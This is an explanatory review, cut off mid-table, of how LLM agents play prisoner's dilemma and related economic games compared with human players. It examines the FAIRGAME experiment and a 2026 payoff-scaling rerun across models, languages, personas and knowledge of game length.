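# How the choices of LLM agents in simple games vary with model, language, personality and knowledge, and how they differ from human choices

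## The games, the human results and what counts as divergence

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers now use these models as players in the simple games that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation, bargaining and fairness. An *LLM agent* is a language model prompted to act as a player, which means it receives a description of the situation and returns a choice. Many of these agents take the place of paid volunteers in experiments, and the value of such an experiment depends on whether the agents choose roughly as the volunteers would have. Agents often choose differently from people, and their choices also vary with the *underlying model* (the particular language model that produces them), the language of the prompt, the personality the prompt assigns, and what the agent knows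 about the game or the other player.

### From prompt to move

An ordinary script runs the game. It writes a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs, the history of earlier rounds and, in some experiments, a *persona*, which is text that assigns the agent a character. The model returns text. The script looks for an action in that text, works out the points, adds the round to the history and writes the next prompt. For the third of ten rounds the prompt might read:

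> You are a cautious person. You are playing 10 rounds with another player. In each round you both choose X or Y at the same time. If you both choose X, you each get 3 points. If you both choose Y, you each get 1. If one chooses X and the other Y, X gets 0 and Y gets 5. Round 1: you X, other X. Round 2: you X, other Y. This is round 3. Reply with X or Y only.

X is the cooperative move here, although the prompt does not use that word. The persona consists only of the words "a cautious person". The other player may be a human, a fixed program or a second agent. If all the players run on the same model, the game is *self-play*. In this set-up, the agent has no memory apart from the history that the script pastes in.

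Details of this loop can affect the results. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reviews an early experiment led by Brookins that prompted GPT-3.5 to pretend to be human and name a choice without explaining it. About 28 per cent of the replies contained no clear choice. A researcher must then drop the reply, ask again or fill in a default, and any of these can change the *cooperation rate*, the share of decisions in which a player takes the cooperative action. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) avoids some of this by requiring one action in a fixed format. Model outputs also usually vary randomly, so researchers run the same game many times, but thirty runs of one model are samples from a single source and are not equivalent to responses from thirty people.

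Older agent-based simulations mostly ran on rules or equations that the researcher fixed in advance, as Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*. A language model is useful in simulations because it can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for and can play different roles. Lu and colleagues add that experiments on agents cost less than experiments on people, are easier to control and repeat, and avoid some ethical difficulties. Some simulators already run policy experiments with tens of thousands of agents, but adding agents does not remove a bias they all share, and agents built on the same underlying model may well share biases.

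### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The usual payoffs are as follows, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yet both players would prefer the 3 points of mutual cooperation. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) sets out the general ranking of payoffs that a dilemma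 needs. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1) and the payoff of the exploited cooperator (0). Researchers often also require that twice the reward exceed the sum of the temptation and the exploited player's payoff, here 6 against 5, so that players do not earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

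When both players know which round is the last, theory still predicts defection in every round of the repeated game. The reasoning, called *backward induction*, starts from the end. In a ten-round game, both players defect in round ten because no rounds follow it. Their choices in round nine then cannot influence round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Defection is no longer dominant, however. Against a partner who copies the player's previous move, always defecting earns 14 points over ten rounds, while always cooperating earns 30 and cooperating in every round but the last earns 32.

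A *decision rule* maps what has happened so far to a player's next choice. Four textbook rules recur in studies of repeated play:

- *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the history.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
- *Win-stay-lose-shift* usually starts by cooperating, repeats its own last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1).

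Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift make the same choices until somebody defects. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on. After the same mistake, two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect in the next round, score 1 each, and then return to cooperation.

People favour a slightly different set of rules. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the most common rules in games with no fixed end are always defect, tit-for-tat and *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. In *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma* (2010), they had people design a strategy to play in their place, and some designed tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

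### What people do in the dilemma

People cooperate far more than backward induction allows, and less as the end approaches. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed the raw data of five experiments, with 340 participants, in which people played a game of known length several times, changing partners between games. Three of the experiments, by Andreoni and Miller, by Cooper and colleagues and by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, had ten rounds per game. Their cooperation rates were:

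| Experiment | First game, round 1 | First game, round 10 | Last game, round 1 | Last game, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 36% | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 60% | 20% | 67% | 27% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 61% | 22% | 93% | 7% |

The fall becomes steeper as people play more games. (Cooper's participants played only two games; the others played twenty.) According to Embrey and colleagues, people learn to follow a threshold rule, cooperating as long as the other player does, up to some chosen round, and then defecting for good. Across the older experiments, the share of play that fitted such a rule rose from 52 per cent in the first game to 79 per cent in the last. Comparisons with LLM agents therefore have to match for experience, because an agent that starts with an empty history resembles a person in their first game.

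Payoffs matter as well. Suppose a player considers only grim trigger and always defect, with the payoffs above and ten rounds. Grim trigger earns 30 points against grim trigger and 9 against always defect, while always defect earns 14 against grim trigger and 10 against itself. If *p* is the chance that the other player uses grim trigger, the two rules do equally well when 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which gives a critical *p* of 1/17, or about 6 per cent. With only four rounds, it is 20 per cent. People tend to start by cooperating more often when the critical *p* is lower. Embrey and colleagues tested this by designing a four-round and an eight-round game with different payoffs but the same critical *p*, and first-round cooperation in the two was statistically indistinguishable.

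Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change *p*, and it seems not to change how often people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers and found no significant effect of payoff scale on first-round cooperation in the games they checked. This evidence suggests that an agent whose cooperation changes when the payoffs go from 3 to 300 behaves differently from most people.

A single human cooperation rate is therefore hard to defend. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) covered 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. It found that the risk of cooperating alone best explains the differences between one-shot games, while the temptation to defect on a cooperator best explains those between games of fixed length. Later work sometimes gives the human range as 20 to 50 per cent, which is a reasonable summary of averages, but people can cooperate more or less than that.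 In Embrey and colleagues' eight-round game with milder payoffs, people cooperated in 60 per cent of decisions during the first fifteen games. In their harshest four-round game, the figure was 15 per cent.

### Public goods, ultimatum and dictator games

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. In a common version, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each point in the pot returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group receives 1.6 points for each point contributed. Each player ends the round with 32 points if everyone contributes everything and 20 if no one contributes. Contributing nothing is still the dominant strategy in a single round, because a contributor gets back only 0.4 of each point.

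In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. The responder can accept the split or reject it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount and the proposer, reasoning by backward induction, offers the smallest one possible. In the *dictator game*, one player decides how much to give and the other cannot refuse, so a player who cares only about money keeps it all.

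Bin Tareaf gathers human figures for all of these games as reference points for a benchmark of twelve models:

| Game | Purely self-interested play | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute nothing | About 50% of the endowment in round 1, about 15% in round 10 |
| Ultimatum | Smallest possible offer, always accepted | 40% offered; 16% of offers rejected |
| Dictator | Give nothing | 28% given |

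The ultimatum figures come from *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), which combined 75 results from 37 papers. Offers varied widely around the average, with 26 per cent in one Peruvian sample and 51 per cent in one Japanese sample. Responders' behaviour differed systematically across regions, but proposers' did not. The paper excluded every study that used imaginary money. LLM agents play only for imaginary money, so any comparison with these figures is between hypothetical and real stakes.

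*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) summarised more than a hundred published experiments on dictator giving. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a later re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann that found the results robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found one, so human results also depend on which options dictators have.

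### Three kinds of divergence, three levels of comparison

An agent can diverge from game theory, from its own behaviour under another condition, or from people, and each finding needs separate evidence. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65.4 per cent of the time in a one-shot dilemma in the Brookins experiment, against 37 per cent for people in a meta-analysis. Game theory predicts a rate of zero, so both people and the model cooperated more than predicted, and the model did so by much more. An agent that always defected would match the theory exactly but be further from the human rate than GPT-3.5 was.

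Divergence between conditions can be measured without human data. If translating a prompt moves an agent's cooperation rate from 65 to 40 per cent, the prompt language affects that agent's choices. Finding out whether language affects people similarly requires a *human baseline*, data from people who played the same or a closely matched game in both languages. Judging whether a persona's effect is humanlike also requires a baseline. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that psychological traits affect human cooperation in indefinitely repeated dilemmas where cooperation can be an equilibrium, so an agent that switches between extremes when one adjective changes may be exaggerating a difference that is weak in people.

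Agreement with people also comes at different levels. Matching the average is the easiest to check and the weakest. A population that always offers 40 per cent of the pie has the same mean as one split evenly between offers of 30 and 50 per cent, and both match the human mean. Researchers have to compare whole distributions to tell them apart, but Oosterbeek and colleagues, who call averages a crude summary of ultimatum data, note that most studies do not report the spread. The spread reflects *heterogeneity*, which is how much individual players in one population differ from each other. In the dictator game, for example, some people keep everything, but the model in the Brookins experiment never did.

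Decision rules are even harder to compare. Two players who always cooperate, two who play tit-for-tat and two who play win-stay-lose-shift all produce a cooperation rate of 100 per cent, but they would respond quite differently to a newcomer who defects. Averages can also mislead about the rules humans use. Embrey and colleagues describe a person who always plans to cooperate for four rounds but at first makes mistakes in following the plan. As the mistakes disappear, early cooperation rises, although the plan has not changed. In other games, researchers study how many steps of "what will the other player do" someone reasons through, known as level-k reasoning. The 11–20 money-request game was designed to reveal this.

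### What an agent can know

"Knowledge" has several meanings in this literature, and experiments that vary one of them can easily disturb another.

Backward induction requires *knowledge of the game's length*. Suppose instead that after each round there is another with probability δ. For two grim-trigger players with the payoffs above, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds up once δ reaches one half. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people cooperate more in games with a random end than in fixed-length games with the same expected number of rounds, and that cooperation does not collapse towards zero as it does in the last round of fixed-length games.

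*Knowledge of the other player* covers whether the partner is a human or a machine, what personality it has and how it has behaved before. This knowledge also affects people. According to Lu and colleagues, they exploit artificial partners more readily than human ones and feel less guilty about it.

*Recognition of the game* can affect people too, as when an economics student has met the dilemma in a lecture, but it is a larger problem with language models. The games in this section, their usual payoffs and the human results are all in published text that a model may have read in training. *Contamination* is the possibility that an agent repeats such a result instead of responding to the situation. It makes agreement with people ambiguous, because an offer of 40 per cent might reflect something like a human sense of fairness or a memory of the literature on ultimatum games. Bin Tareaf tests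 for recognition by asking a model, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. Since a model can recognise a game and still work out its move, he also alters the payoffs until the published human result is no longer the profitable choice, and observes whether the agent follows the published result or the new payoffs.

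## FAIRGAME: four models, five languages, two personalities and a known or unknown ending

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) crossed four conditions in a single design: the underlying model, the prompt language, the persona and knowledge of the game's length. This lets them test whether, for example, a selfish persona has the same effect in Arabic as in English, which they could not do by changing one condition at a time. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025. The software they wrote for the experiment is also called FAIRGAME, short for Framework for AI Agents Bias Recognition using Game Theory. The agents played in pairs, always in self-play, and no people took part. The results can show how agents diverge from game theory and from each other, but comparing them with people requires data from separate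 human experiments.

### How a game runs

A FAIRGAME experiment starts from a configuration file and a prompt template. The configuration file contains the settings, including the number of rounds, whether the agents know that number, the model, the languages, the personas and the payoffs. The template is the text of the game with blanks to fill in, and each language has its own version. The software checks that the two files are compatible, builds one game for every combination of personas, and fills in the blanks again each round.

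*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the prisoner's dilemma by the same team, includes the English template. The agent reads that it is "agent1", that it is cooperative (or selfish), and that it and its opponent are under arrest in separate cells. The text then gives the current round number, the penalty for each combination of choices, an instruction to minimise the agent's own penalties, and the history so far. It ends by asking for only the agent's choice. The actions have neutral names, Option A for defection and Option B for cooperation. To withhold the game's length, the software omits only the sentence that gives the total number of rounds.

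The prison story makes the game easy to recognise. The instruction to minimise one's own penalties also conflicts with a cooperative persona, and models may resolve this differently.

In each round, the software prompts the agents, records their choices, computes their penalties and updates the history. In the published outline of this loop, the first agent's move enters the history before the software prompts the second agent. If the program worked that way, the second agent would see its partner's choice before making its own. The outline is probably a simplification, because it also has the software compute the first agent's penalty before the second agent has moved, which is impossible.

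The five languages were English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Buscemi and colleagues translated the English template by machine and had native speakers edit the result. At least one error remained. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a rerun on newer models, reports that the Arabic and Chinese templates list penalties but ask the agent to maximise a reward. Differences between the English and Arabic results may therefore be partly due to wording.

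Neither agent knew its opponent's personality, and the agents exchanged no messages, although the software allows both. The same team's follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), let agents exchange messages.

### Which four models

The results cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and Mistral Large from Mistral AI. The list of model settings covers a different set of four models.

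| Model in the results | Model in the list of settings | Temperature in that list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.9 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None (Gemini Pro 1.5 appears instead) | None for Claude; 0.9 for Gemini |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models, and no entry gives settings for Claude. The Gemini entry's version identifier belongs to a different model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Proverbio and colleagues also list Gemini in their methods but Claude in their results. The listed settings and the reported results clearly match only for Llama and Mistral.

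*Temperature* controls how random a model's output is. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most probable word. At 1.0, it draws each word with the probability it has computed for that word. Buscemi and colleagues used the providers' recommended default settings, which makes sense if the aim is to test products as people normally use them. But a difference in consistency between Mistral at 0.3 and GPT at 1.0 could then come from the models or from the settings.

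Proverbio and colleagues date the GPT version to February 2025. The findings are about early-2025 models, which several newer generations have since replaced.

### Three versions of the dilemma

The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers are better.

| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects on a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 each | 6 each | Defector 0, cooperator 10 |
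| Harsh | 5 each | 8 each | Defector 0, cooperator 10 |
| Mild | 2 each | 8 each | Defector 0, cooperator 10 |

Defection is dominant in all three versions. A player who defects gets a penalty of 0 instead of 2 or 5 if the other player cooperates, and 6 or 8 instead of 10 if the other player defects. Buscemi and colleagues rank the versions by how much lower each player's penalty is when both cooperate than when both defect. The difference is 4 points in the conventional version, 3 in the harsh one and 6 in the mild one.

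In the harsh version, two players who take turns exploiting each other lose an average of 5 each per round, alternating between 0 and 10, and they also lose 5 each when both cooperate. Researchers often require that steady cooperation beat taking turns in a repeated dilemma, but here the two are equal. Two agents that each defect half the time could therefore be doing exactly as well as two that always cooperate. In the other two versions, players lose an average of 5 per round by taking turns and 2 by cooperating.

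Buscemi and colleagues report the results of the dilemma mainly as the agents' final penalties, which makes it hard to tell what the agents chose. In the harsh version, a pair receives 10 penalty points in a round if both cooperate and also 10 if one exploits the other, so the combined penalty is the same in both cases. Even in the conventional version, an agent's penalty depends on its partner's choice as well as its own. An agent with a high total may have defected throughout against another defector, or it may have cooperated with a partner that defected.

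The experiment produced 72,000 decisions. Three matrices, three pairings of personas (both cooperative, both selfish, one of each) and two knowledge conditions give 18 distinct games. Each of the four models played each game ten times in each of the five languages, for ten rounds, with two decisions per round:

4 models × 5 languages × 18 games × 10 repeats × 10 rounds × 2 players = 72,000

The total of 72,000 decisions seems to cover only the dilemma. The second game, the Battle of the Sexes, had a single matrix and so six combinations of pairing and knowledge, which would add 24,000 decisions by the same calculation. The number of independent observations is much smaller than 72,000, since each decision within a game depends on the earlier ones. The dilemma was played 3,600 times, ten for each combination of conditions.

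### Persona and language in the dilemma

In most conditions the agents tended to defect. Pairs of selfish agents had high penalties that varied little from game to game. In mixed pairs the selfish agent exploited the cooperative one, which ended with the higher penalty.

How much higher would depend on the cooperative agent's decision rule. Suppose its partner defects in all ten rounds of the conventional version. If the cooperative agent plays tit-for-tat, it loses 10 points in the first round and 6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 64 against its partner's 54. If it always cooperates, it loses 100 points and its partner loses none. Both results fit the description that selfish agents exploit cooperative ones, even though the tit-for-tat agent is exploited only in the first round. Buscemi and colleagues did not try to identify the agents' decision rules.

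Penalties were generally lower in English, especially for GPT-4o and Claude. They were high in Chinese and Vietnamese, particularly for Mistral, and in French and Arabic they were also high and varied widely. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble interpreting the game in some languages, or that cultural differences in the training data contribute. The design cannot separate these explanations from each other or from the effects of differences between the translated templates.

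The effect of personality also depended on language. Proverbio and colleagues, using only the conventional matrix, found that pairs of cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties of all in English and the highest in the other four languages. With Mistral, selfish pairs did better than cooperative pairs, while with Llama it was nearly the reverse. So the word "cooperative" in a prompt did not reliably produce cooperation, and averaging over languages or models would have hidden this.

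FAIRGAME lets a researcher leave out the persona, but every agent in this experiment was given a cooperative or selfish one. The results therefore do not show how the models play by default. This also limits any comparison with people, because participants in the usual laboratory games are not told beforehand that they are selfish.

### Payoffs and the course of play

All four models defected more in the harsh version than in the conventional one, and cooperated more in the mild version. The choices of GPT-4o and Mistral changed most between versions, and those of Claude and Llama changed least.

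The direction fits the theory of games without a known end. Suppose that another round follows each round with probability δ and that both players use grim trigger, cooperating until the first defection. In the conventional version, cooperating forever gives a total expected penalty of 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now gives no penalty in this round and 6 in every later one, for an expected total of 6δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating therefore gives the lower penalty when δ exceeds 1/3. The same calculation gives a threshold of 5/8 for the harsh version and 1/4 for the mild one, so cooperation is hardest to sustain in the harsh version and easiest in the mild one.

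For a known ten-round game, the human evidence is less clear. The critical belief described in the previous section (how likely the other player must be to use grim trigger before it beats always defecting) is about 11 per cent in the conventional version, 8 per cent in the harsh one and 4 per cent in the mild one. By that measure, people should cooperate slightly more in the harsh version than in the conventional one. But Mengel's review found that the temptation to defect on a cooperator best explains differences between games of fixed length. That temptation is 5 points in the harsh version and 2 in the others, which suggests people would cooperate less in the harsh version. People would need to play these three matrices to show whether the agents' ordering is humanlike.

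Claude and Llama cooperated more as the game went on. Mistral's cooperation was stable in the conventional and harsh versions and rose markedly in the mild one. GPT-4o grew more cooperative in the harsh version and more selfish in the other two. Embrey and colleagues' re-analysis showed that people usually become less cooperative in ten-round games with a known end, so Claude and Llama appear to have moved in the opposite direction. However, the published trajectories average over known and unknown endings and over all the personas, so agents that knew the length might have defected in round ten without changing the average much.

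### Does a known ending help or hurt cooperation?

Buscemi and colleagues report that agents cooperated more when they knew the game would last ten rounds. Penalties fell most in pairs with at least one cooperative agent, while pairs of selfish agents kept defecting whether or not they knew the length. Penalties fell sharply for Claude and GPT-4o, especially in English, but hardly changed for Mistral. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that agents who know the length can plan for the endgame.

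Game theory predicts the reverse, because a player who knows which round is last can use backward induction and conclude that they should defect from the start. A player who doesn't know the length has no last round to reason back from, so cooperation can make sense if another round seems likely enough.

The finding may also be the wrong way round. The captions describe the two sets of results as games in which agents did or did not know the opponent's personality, but no agent was told the opponent's personality. The two sets are probably the known and unknown endings, mislabelled. If so, the labels could also have been swapped, which would reverse the conclusion. Proverbio and colleagues, who used the same models, languages and personas, make the same mistake about personality but report the opposite result, that penalties were generally lower when the number of rounds was unknown. The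 safest reading is that announcing the number of rounds changed behaviour in some models, but the two accounts disagree on the direction.

Human experiments come in two kinds here, and the distinction is important. In the first, people know the probability of another round. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students play dilemmas that either lasted a fixed number of rounds or continued on the roll of a four-sided die. In one comparison, the fixed game had four rounds and the die gave a three-in-four chance of continuing, which also makes four rounds on average. These are the cooperation rates after the first three games:

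| | Known four rounds | Random end, four rounds expected |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| Round 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

Cooperation in the last round of the fixed game was about as low as in a game played only once. But the gap took time to appear. Over all rounds of their first game, people cooperated 31.6 per cent of the time with a fixed end and 40.4 per cent with a random one, but in their second and third games they cooperated slightly more with the fixed end. FAIRGAME's agents began every game with an empty history, so they resemble inexperienced players, for whom this evidence is weaker.

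Agents with no information about the game's length were also in a different position from Dal Bó's students, who knew the chance of another round. FAIRGAME's method was closest to that of experiments that do not tell players when the game will end. Dal Bó objects to that method because the experimenter cannot control how likely players think another round is.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, tested known and unknown endings with 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, ten pairs to a condition. One group knew that the game would last 22 rounds, and a second knew only that it would last at least 22. Two more groups knew that after round 22 the game would continue with a probability of 1/6 or 5/6. Over the first 22 rounds, cooperation was 41.8 per cent with the known end, 51.1 per cent with the unknown one, and 60.0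 and 61.3 per cent with the two random ends. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten pairs per group when some pairs cooperated almost always and others almost never. With the known end, however, cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds. Without those rounds, the gap between the known and unknown ends shrinks to 44.2 against 48.7 per cent.

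So in people a known ending reduces cooperation mainly near the end, and experience strengthens the effect. If FAIRGAME's agents did cooperate more with a known ending, they departed from backward induction and showed no sign of the human pattern. One possible explanation is that an agent that isn't told the length knows only that it is in round 1 and can't count on a second. An agent told there are ten rounds can expect nine more chances to reward or punish the other player, which could make early cooperation look worthwhile. The later published version of the Royal Holloway experiment, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2012), offers some support for this idea, reporting that people cooperate more in games with a longer expected length. Comparing a known ten-round game with known games of two or five rounds would test the explanation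 directly, as would plotting round-ten cooperation for the agents that knew the length.

### The Battle of the Sexes

The second game is a coordination game in which two players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. If both choose A, the first gets 10 points and the second 7. If both choose B, the first gets 7 and the second 10. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Either matched outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and players who alternate between the two average 8.5 points each. Knowing which round is last does not undermine coordination here, because matching is still in both players' interest in that round.

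The agents generally coordinated, but selfish personas sharply reduced coordination and left the agents with low payoffs. This would happen if each selfish agent held out for its own favourite. Such an agent is not selfish in the economist's sense, since giving way would earn it 7 points instead of nothing. The model seems to have treated "selfish" as a style of play and followed it even though this lowered its payoff.

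French-speaking agents were the most cooperative in this game, for all four models. In the dilemma, penalties were lowest in English. The effect of language on cooperation therefore depends on the game.

Coordination improved over the ten rounds for every model, but by very different amounts. In the first round, GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral agents picked opposite options more often than they would have by chance, while Claude agents already matched more often. By the end, Claude was close to perfect coordination and GPT-4o had reached a moderate level, but Mistral still mismatched fairly often. Llama remained largely uncoordinated even though it had become more cooperative in the dilemma, so a model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

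### Four scores for stability

Buscemi and colleagues defined four scores to compare the models. In their formulas, *y* stands for the results and *Z* for the largest value, which scales each score to between 0 and 1.

- *Internal variability* = Var(*y*) / *Z*, taken over the model's whole set of results.
- *Cross-language inconsistency* = the variance between languages of the average result over rounds, averaged over persona pairings and knowledge conditions, divided by *Z*.
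- *Payoff sensitivity* = the mean over rounds of |*y*(harsh) − *y*(mild)|, divided by *Z*, where each *y* is an average over all the other conditions.
- *Variability over rounds* = the variance of *y* from round to round, averaged over the versions of the game, divided by *Z*.

Higher scores count as worse. In the dilemma, Mistral had the highest internal variability and variability over rounds, GPT-4o had the highest payoff sensitivity, and Llama was the most stable overall. In the Battle of the Sexes, Mistral was the least consistent across languages and Claude varied most over rounds. Payoff sensitivity does not apply to that game because it had only one matrix. For cross-language inconsistency in the conventional dilemma, Proverbio and colleagues report scores of 0.79 for Claude (the highest), 0.42 for Llama and 0.37 for GPT-4o. The scale is not entirely clear, because the highest score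 would be 1 if *Z* were the largest value among the four models.

Buscemi and colleagues describe the first score, internal variability, as the variance when a model plays the same scenario several times, but the formula pools every language, persona and knowledge condition. Suppose a model's cooperative pairs always cooperate and its selfish pairs always defect. In the conventional version, each agent's total penalty is then 20 in every game between cooperative agents and 60 in every game between selfish ones. The variance across repeats of the same scenario is zero, but the pooled variance, with equal numbers of each pairing, is 400. A high score can therefore mean that a model is erratic or that it follows its persona faithfully. This may explain why Buscemi and colleagues call GPT-4o's results in the Battle of the Sexes very precise but give it an internal variability similar to Mistral's.

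Payoff sensitivity has a similar weakness if *y* is a penalty. Mutual cooperation carries a penalty of 5 in the harsh version and 2 in the mild one, so an agent that always cooperates would look sensitive to the payoffs without changing its behaviour. Averaging over the other conditions first can also hide real changes in behaviour, for example if a model cooperates more in French and less in Arabic when the payoffs change.

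An agent can score low without playing like a person. One that always defects, in every language and under every persona, would score close to perfect. People who cooperate early in a game and defect near its end would score badly on variability over rounds, and so would agents that learn to coordinate. Claude's poor score on this measure in the Battle of the Sexes may just reflect its progress towards near-perfect coordination. The scores could help someone who needs a predictable agent, but a researcher who wants an agent to stand in for people would want one that varies as people do.

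### A disguised dilemma and two famous names

Buscemi and colleagues also asked whether the agents were responding to the game or recalling it. When questioned about classic games, the models gave answers that showed detailed knowledge of them, including the best strategies and the lessons about selfish and cooperative behaviour. The researchers then replaced the prison story with one about plane crash survivors on an uninhabited island, who had to decide whether to join in hunting. The prompt described the consequences in words, such as starvation if cooperation failed, instead of numbers.

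Cooperation stayed "consistently high", in line with the main results. When asked directly, the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma despite the disguise, so the test could not separate a general tendency to cooperate from knowledge of a familiar game.

Even a successful disguise would have left questions. Buscemi and colleagues had described the main results as mostly defection, which is hard to reconcile with consistently high cooperation. The new story may also have changed the incentives, because if everyone starves unless they hunt together, a survivor who refuses to help may starve too, and defection need not be dominant. A model that names the game when asked may also not have used that knowledge when choosing its move. Systematic tests for memorised results, such as Bin Tareaf's altered payoffs, handle this last problem better because they measure the agent's moves.

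In a final variation, an agent given the identity of Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its partner, and one given the identity of Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. These identities brought in knowledge from outside the payoff matrix, which is presumably why the main experiment used the neutral names "agent1" and "agent2". The results are strong evidence that the models can act out a character, but a person playing Gandhi would probably cooperate too. To learn whether the agents choose as ordinary people do, researchers would need to compare them with people who are not playing a part.

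## The same dilemma with rescaled payoffs: five newer models in 2026

FAIRGAME's harsh and mild versions of the dilemma changed both the incentives and the printed numbers, so either could explain why the agents behaved differently. Han and colleagues changed only the numbers, by multiplying every penalty in the conventional version by the same factor. They had five newer models play the game at ten scales between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran the games in August and September 2026, and the journal *Interface Focus* has accepted the paper. No people took part, so the comparison with human behaviour must rely on other experiments.

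### Why the scale should not matter

These are the penalties at three of the ten scales:

| Scale | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects on a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 each | 0.6 each | Defector 0, cooperator 1 |
| 1 | 2 each | 6 each | Defector 0, cooperator 10 |
| 10 | 20 each | 60 each | Defector 0, cooperator 100 |

Defecting saves 0.2, 2 or 20 points against a cooperator and 0.4, 4 or 40 against a defector. The saving is always positive, so defection is dominant in all three rows. When the game is repeated with a random end, two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation in the conventional version if the chance of another round exceeds 1/3, as the previous section showed. Rescaling multiplies the expected penalties from cooperating and from defecting by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 1/3.

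This argument assumes that the player cares only about the points. Suppose that defecting makes a player feel guilty, and that the guilt is as bad as 3 penalty points whatever the scale. At a scale of 0.1, defecting saves at most 0.4 points, so the player cooperates. At a scale of 10, it saves at least 20, so the player defects. With real money, it also matters that ten times the money may not be ten times as good.

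The prediction of no effect also assumes that players maximise their points, taking the better option however small its advantage. Other models of behaviour can predict an effect. Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better, and who copy more reliably when the difference in payoffs is large. In that population, always defect has a long-run share of 27 per cent at scale 0.01 and practically 100 per cent at scale 100. The language models matched neither this prediction nor the prediction of no effect. The share of their play that most resembled always defect fell from 44 per cent at the smallest scale to 28 per cent at the largest, mostly because of two of the five models.

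### The design

The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Each was either small or ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. These results don't rule out that a stronger model would notice that the scale is irrelevant if it reasoned first.

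Each model played against itself in FAIRGAME's five languages, with agents that the prompt described as cooperative or selfish. There were four persona pairings, counting the two orders of a mixed pair separately, and ten repeats of everything:

5 models × 10 scales × 5 languages × 4 pairings × 10 repeats = 10,000 games

With ten rounds and two players, that makes 200,000 decisions. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played the same games, but Han and colleagues report its results in an appendix. Google offered it under a provisional name, so other researchers can't be sure of getting the same model.

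When the software could not read a reply, it recorded a defection, which could lower a measured cooperation rate but not raise it. Unreadable replies seem to have been rare, reportedly at most 2 per cent, and Gemini 3.5, the only model with complete records, had none.

### Five different responses

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the payoff scale. The table shows the rates in per cent, averaged over languages and personas. The last row shows the difference between each column's highest and lowest rates, in percentage points.

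| Scale | Claude | GPT | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen | Grok | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 47.6 | 27.4 | 47.7 |
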